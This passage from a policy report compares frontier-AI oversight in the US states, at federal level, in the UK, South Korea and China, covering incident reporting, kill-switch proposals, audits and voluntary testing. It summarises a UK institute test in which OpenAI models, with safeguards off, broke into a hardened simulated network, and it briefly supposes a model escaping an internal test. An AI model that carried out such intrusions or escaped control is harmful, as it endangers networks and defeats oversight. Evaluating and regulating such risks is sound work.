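Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under the state's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence while OpenAI tells users the product is safe. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

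### New York's RAISE Act

New York will have something closer to a specialised regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

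New York's law has the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as California's, but a much shorter deadline for reporting an incident, at 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the reports are exempt from New York's public records law. California exempts its reports too, but its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

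Large developers must register with New York through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026. The state will publish a list of registered developers, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). After notice and a hearing, it can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register or to correct false information. A full year of these charges would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It also reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027.

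In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office had just hired its first full-time employee. Hochul also suggested that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James added a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James (2026) wrote in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* that the unit will also handle data privacy, digital scams and online safety, so it will have to divide its attention between these and frontier models.

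The EU could usefully copy how New York funds its office. Large developers must share the cost of running it, under the Act's section on developer disclosure, published by the New York State Senate. The office can therefore grow without competing for tax money, whereas the EU's AI Office depends on the EU budget for new posts.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override both state laws. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. A coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed the attempt, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out of the bill.

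President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force must convince a judge that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. California's SB 53 remains in force, and New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act on schedule.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's if they are at least as strict. A company could then file one report instead of two, and California could still penalise it for failing to file.

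Congress could also create a federal regulator. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to supply code, training data or model weights on request, and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day if they released an advanced model without taking part. This would be stronger than any power the Commission has, because it would make participation in testing a condition of release. The bill has not passed, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027. Barmann mentions a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November.

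### Testing agreements and the White House Accord

The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. No law requires a company to sign such an agreement or to delay a model that CAISI considers dangerous.

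The US government can still act, as its June 2026 emergency order on Mythos 5 showed. But such orders are imprecise and give companies little idea of what they must do to avoid another.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends the voluntary approach from testing to auditing. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The federal vision that the companies endorsed favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

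On 3 December, the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Meta agreed even though it had refused to sign any part of the EU's Code. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what those auditors must check.

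The Accord contains no penalty for breaking these promises, but other laws may cover some breaches. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and state attorneys general have similar powers. A company that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one would risk legal action, but one that hired a weak auditor probably wouldn't, because it would have kept its promise.

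SB 53 offers a more direct route to enforcement. It forbids false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also lets California penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. If a company wrote the Accord's audit into that framework, California could enforce what is otherwise a voluntary federal promise, so a cautious company might leave the audit out.

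California has also set rules for AI auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that they would add to a patchwork of conflicting standards. The law firm WilmerHale notes that Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws.

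The laws cover only audits needed to comply with state law, and SB 53 doesn't require any audits. So for now, the laws do more to regulate auditors than to make frontier developers hire them. Registration alone also doesn't make an auditor independent of its customers.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British institute has no power to demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the institute still depends on companies' agreement. Its strength is its technical staff, who number more than 100, compared with 38 in the AI Office's safety team. It also buys evaluations from outside organisations, and in 2024 it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities.

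A test published on 1 December 2026 illustrates what companies will share voluntarily. The institute asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to break into its most difficult simulated company network, which it had hardened and built without a deliberate way in. Both models succeeded unaided in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a criminal with $1,000 could pay for five attempts.

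OpenAI let the institute test the models with their safeguards off. The results supported the company's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk. A regulator would want the same kind of evidence before ordering new safeguards.

The institute disclosed that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore don't show that either model would succeed against a company whose security staff were watching. A regulator that wanted to use the results against OpenAI would need to repeat the test without the error.

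The institute's access to a model also depends on the company. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without a prior test by the institute. A very bad test result can embarrass a company or alarm ministers, but it has no legal effect by itself.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of the most capable AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A government decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10^26 FLOP and adds other criteria.

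If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents, send officials into a company's offices and order the company to stop or correct the violation. The Commission can't enter a model provider's offices. But the Act doesn't explicitly let the ministry test models. The maximum fine of 30 million won is trivial for a frontier developer, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean enforcement will therefore depend mostly on whether companies value their relationship with the government.

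China regulates services instead of setting a compute threshold. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, providers must explain their training data and algorithms and give officials technical support. The authorities can suspend a service or impose penalties under other data and cybersecurity laws. The measures exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so it is unclear whether they would cover a model's escape from an internal test.

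A national standard explains how to carry out the security assessment. It lists 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider, or a firm it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a 1,000-question test, up to 100 answers can be unacceptable, and the overall score wouldn't show whether most of those concerned one minority.

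China's broad powers also support censorship. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and regulators can use the same inspections to find models that are biased or that criticise the government. Other countries could adopt the separate list of discrimination risks without the censorship.

### Who deals with discrimination

Of the regimes outside the EU compared here, only China's directly requires providers to prevent discrimination in general-purpose models. The duty covers training data, algorithm design and the service itself, and the listed grounds include ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health. The EU's rules come closest to this, since discrimination can count as a systemic risk, but providers don't have to include it in their final list of risks.

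South Korea addresses these risks mainly by regulating particular uses of AI. Its Act treats AI for hiring and loan decisions as "high-impact" and requires the companies involved to manage risks, explain results and keep people in charge. They should also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, though the Act doesn't strictly require this.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not address discrimination. Their definition of harm is based on deaths, injuries and property damage, so unfair rejections would not meet it, however many there were. California regulates employers instead. WilmerHale reports that SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems for disciplinary or dismissal decisions. State and federal equality laws also apply, and the case against Workday may clarify how far they cover suppliers of hiring software. None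 of these laws requires the developer of the underlying model to test it for bias before release.

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concentrates on national security. A rejected job applicant in London or New York therefore has to rely on equality law, usually in a claim against the employer, and has little chance of seeing how the model behaves for other people.

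### Strong testers or strong powers

Voluntary testing has worked well with cooperative companies. It is quick and needs no legal decision, and engineers on both sides can fix a broken test together. Companies may also share more with an institute that can't fine them. The British institute has published detailed tests of frontier models, while the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation under its own powers.

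The weakness is that the companies decide what cooperation includes. An institute that publishes unwelcome results may receive the next model later or not at all, which could make it more cautious. OpenAI shared its models with British testers while, according to California, it was withholding details of its incidents. A company can gain much more from an expert test of its product than from handing over a full record of its failures.

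A regulator can also have legal powers but too few staff to use them. It might be able to demand a model's weights, for example, but have no one who knows how to analyze them. New York could soon have this problem with incident reports, which it must be able to understand within days.

If a government can start with only legal powers or skilled testers, legal powers are probably the better choice, even though good testers are hard to recruit. An understaffed regulator can hire outside evaluators, as the AI Office has done, or work with the British institute through the international network they both belong to. A well-staffed institute without legal powers can't force a developer to give it access to a model. The case for voluntary testing is stronger in the short term, because laws take years to pass and new models appear every few months.
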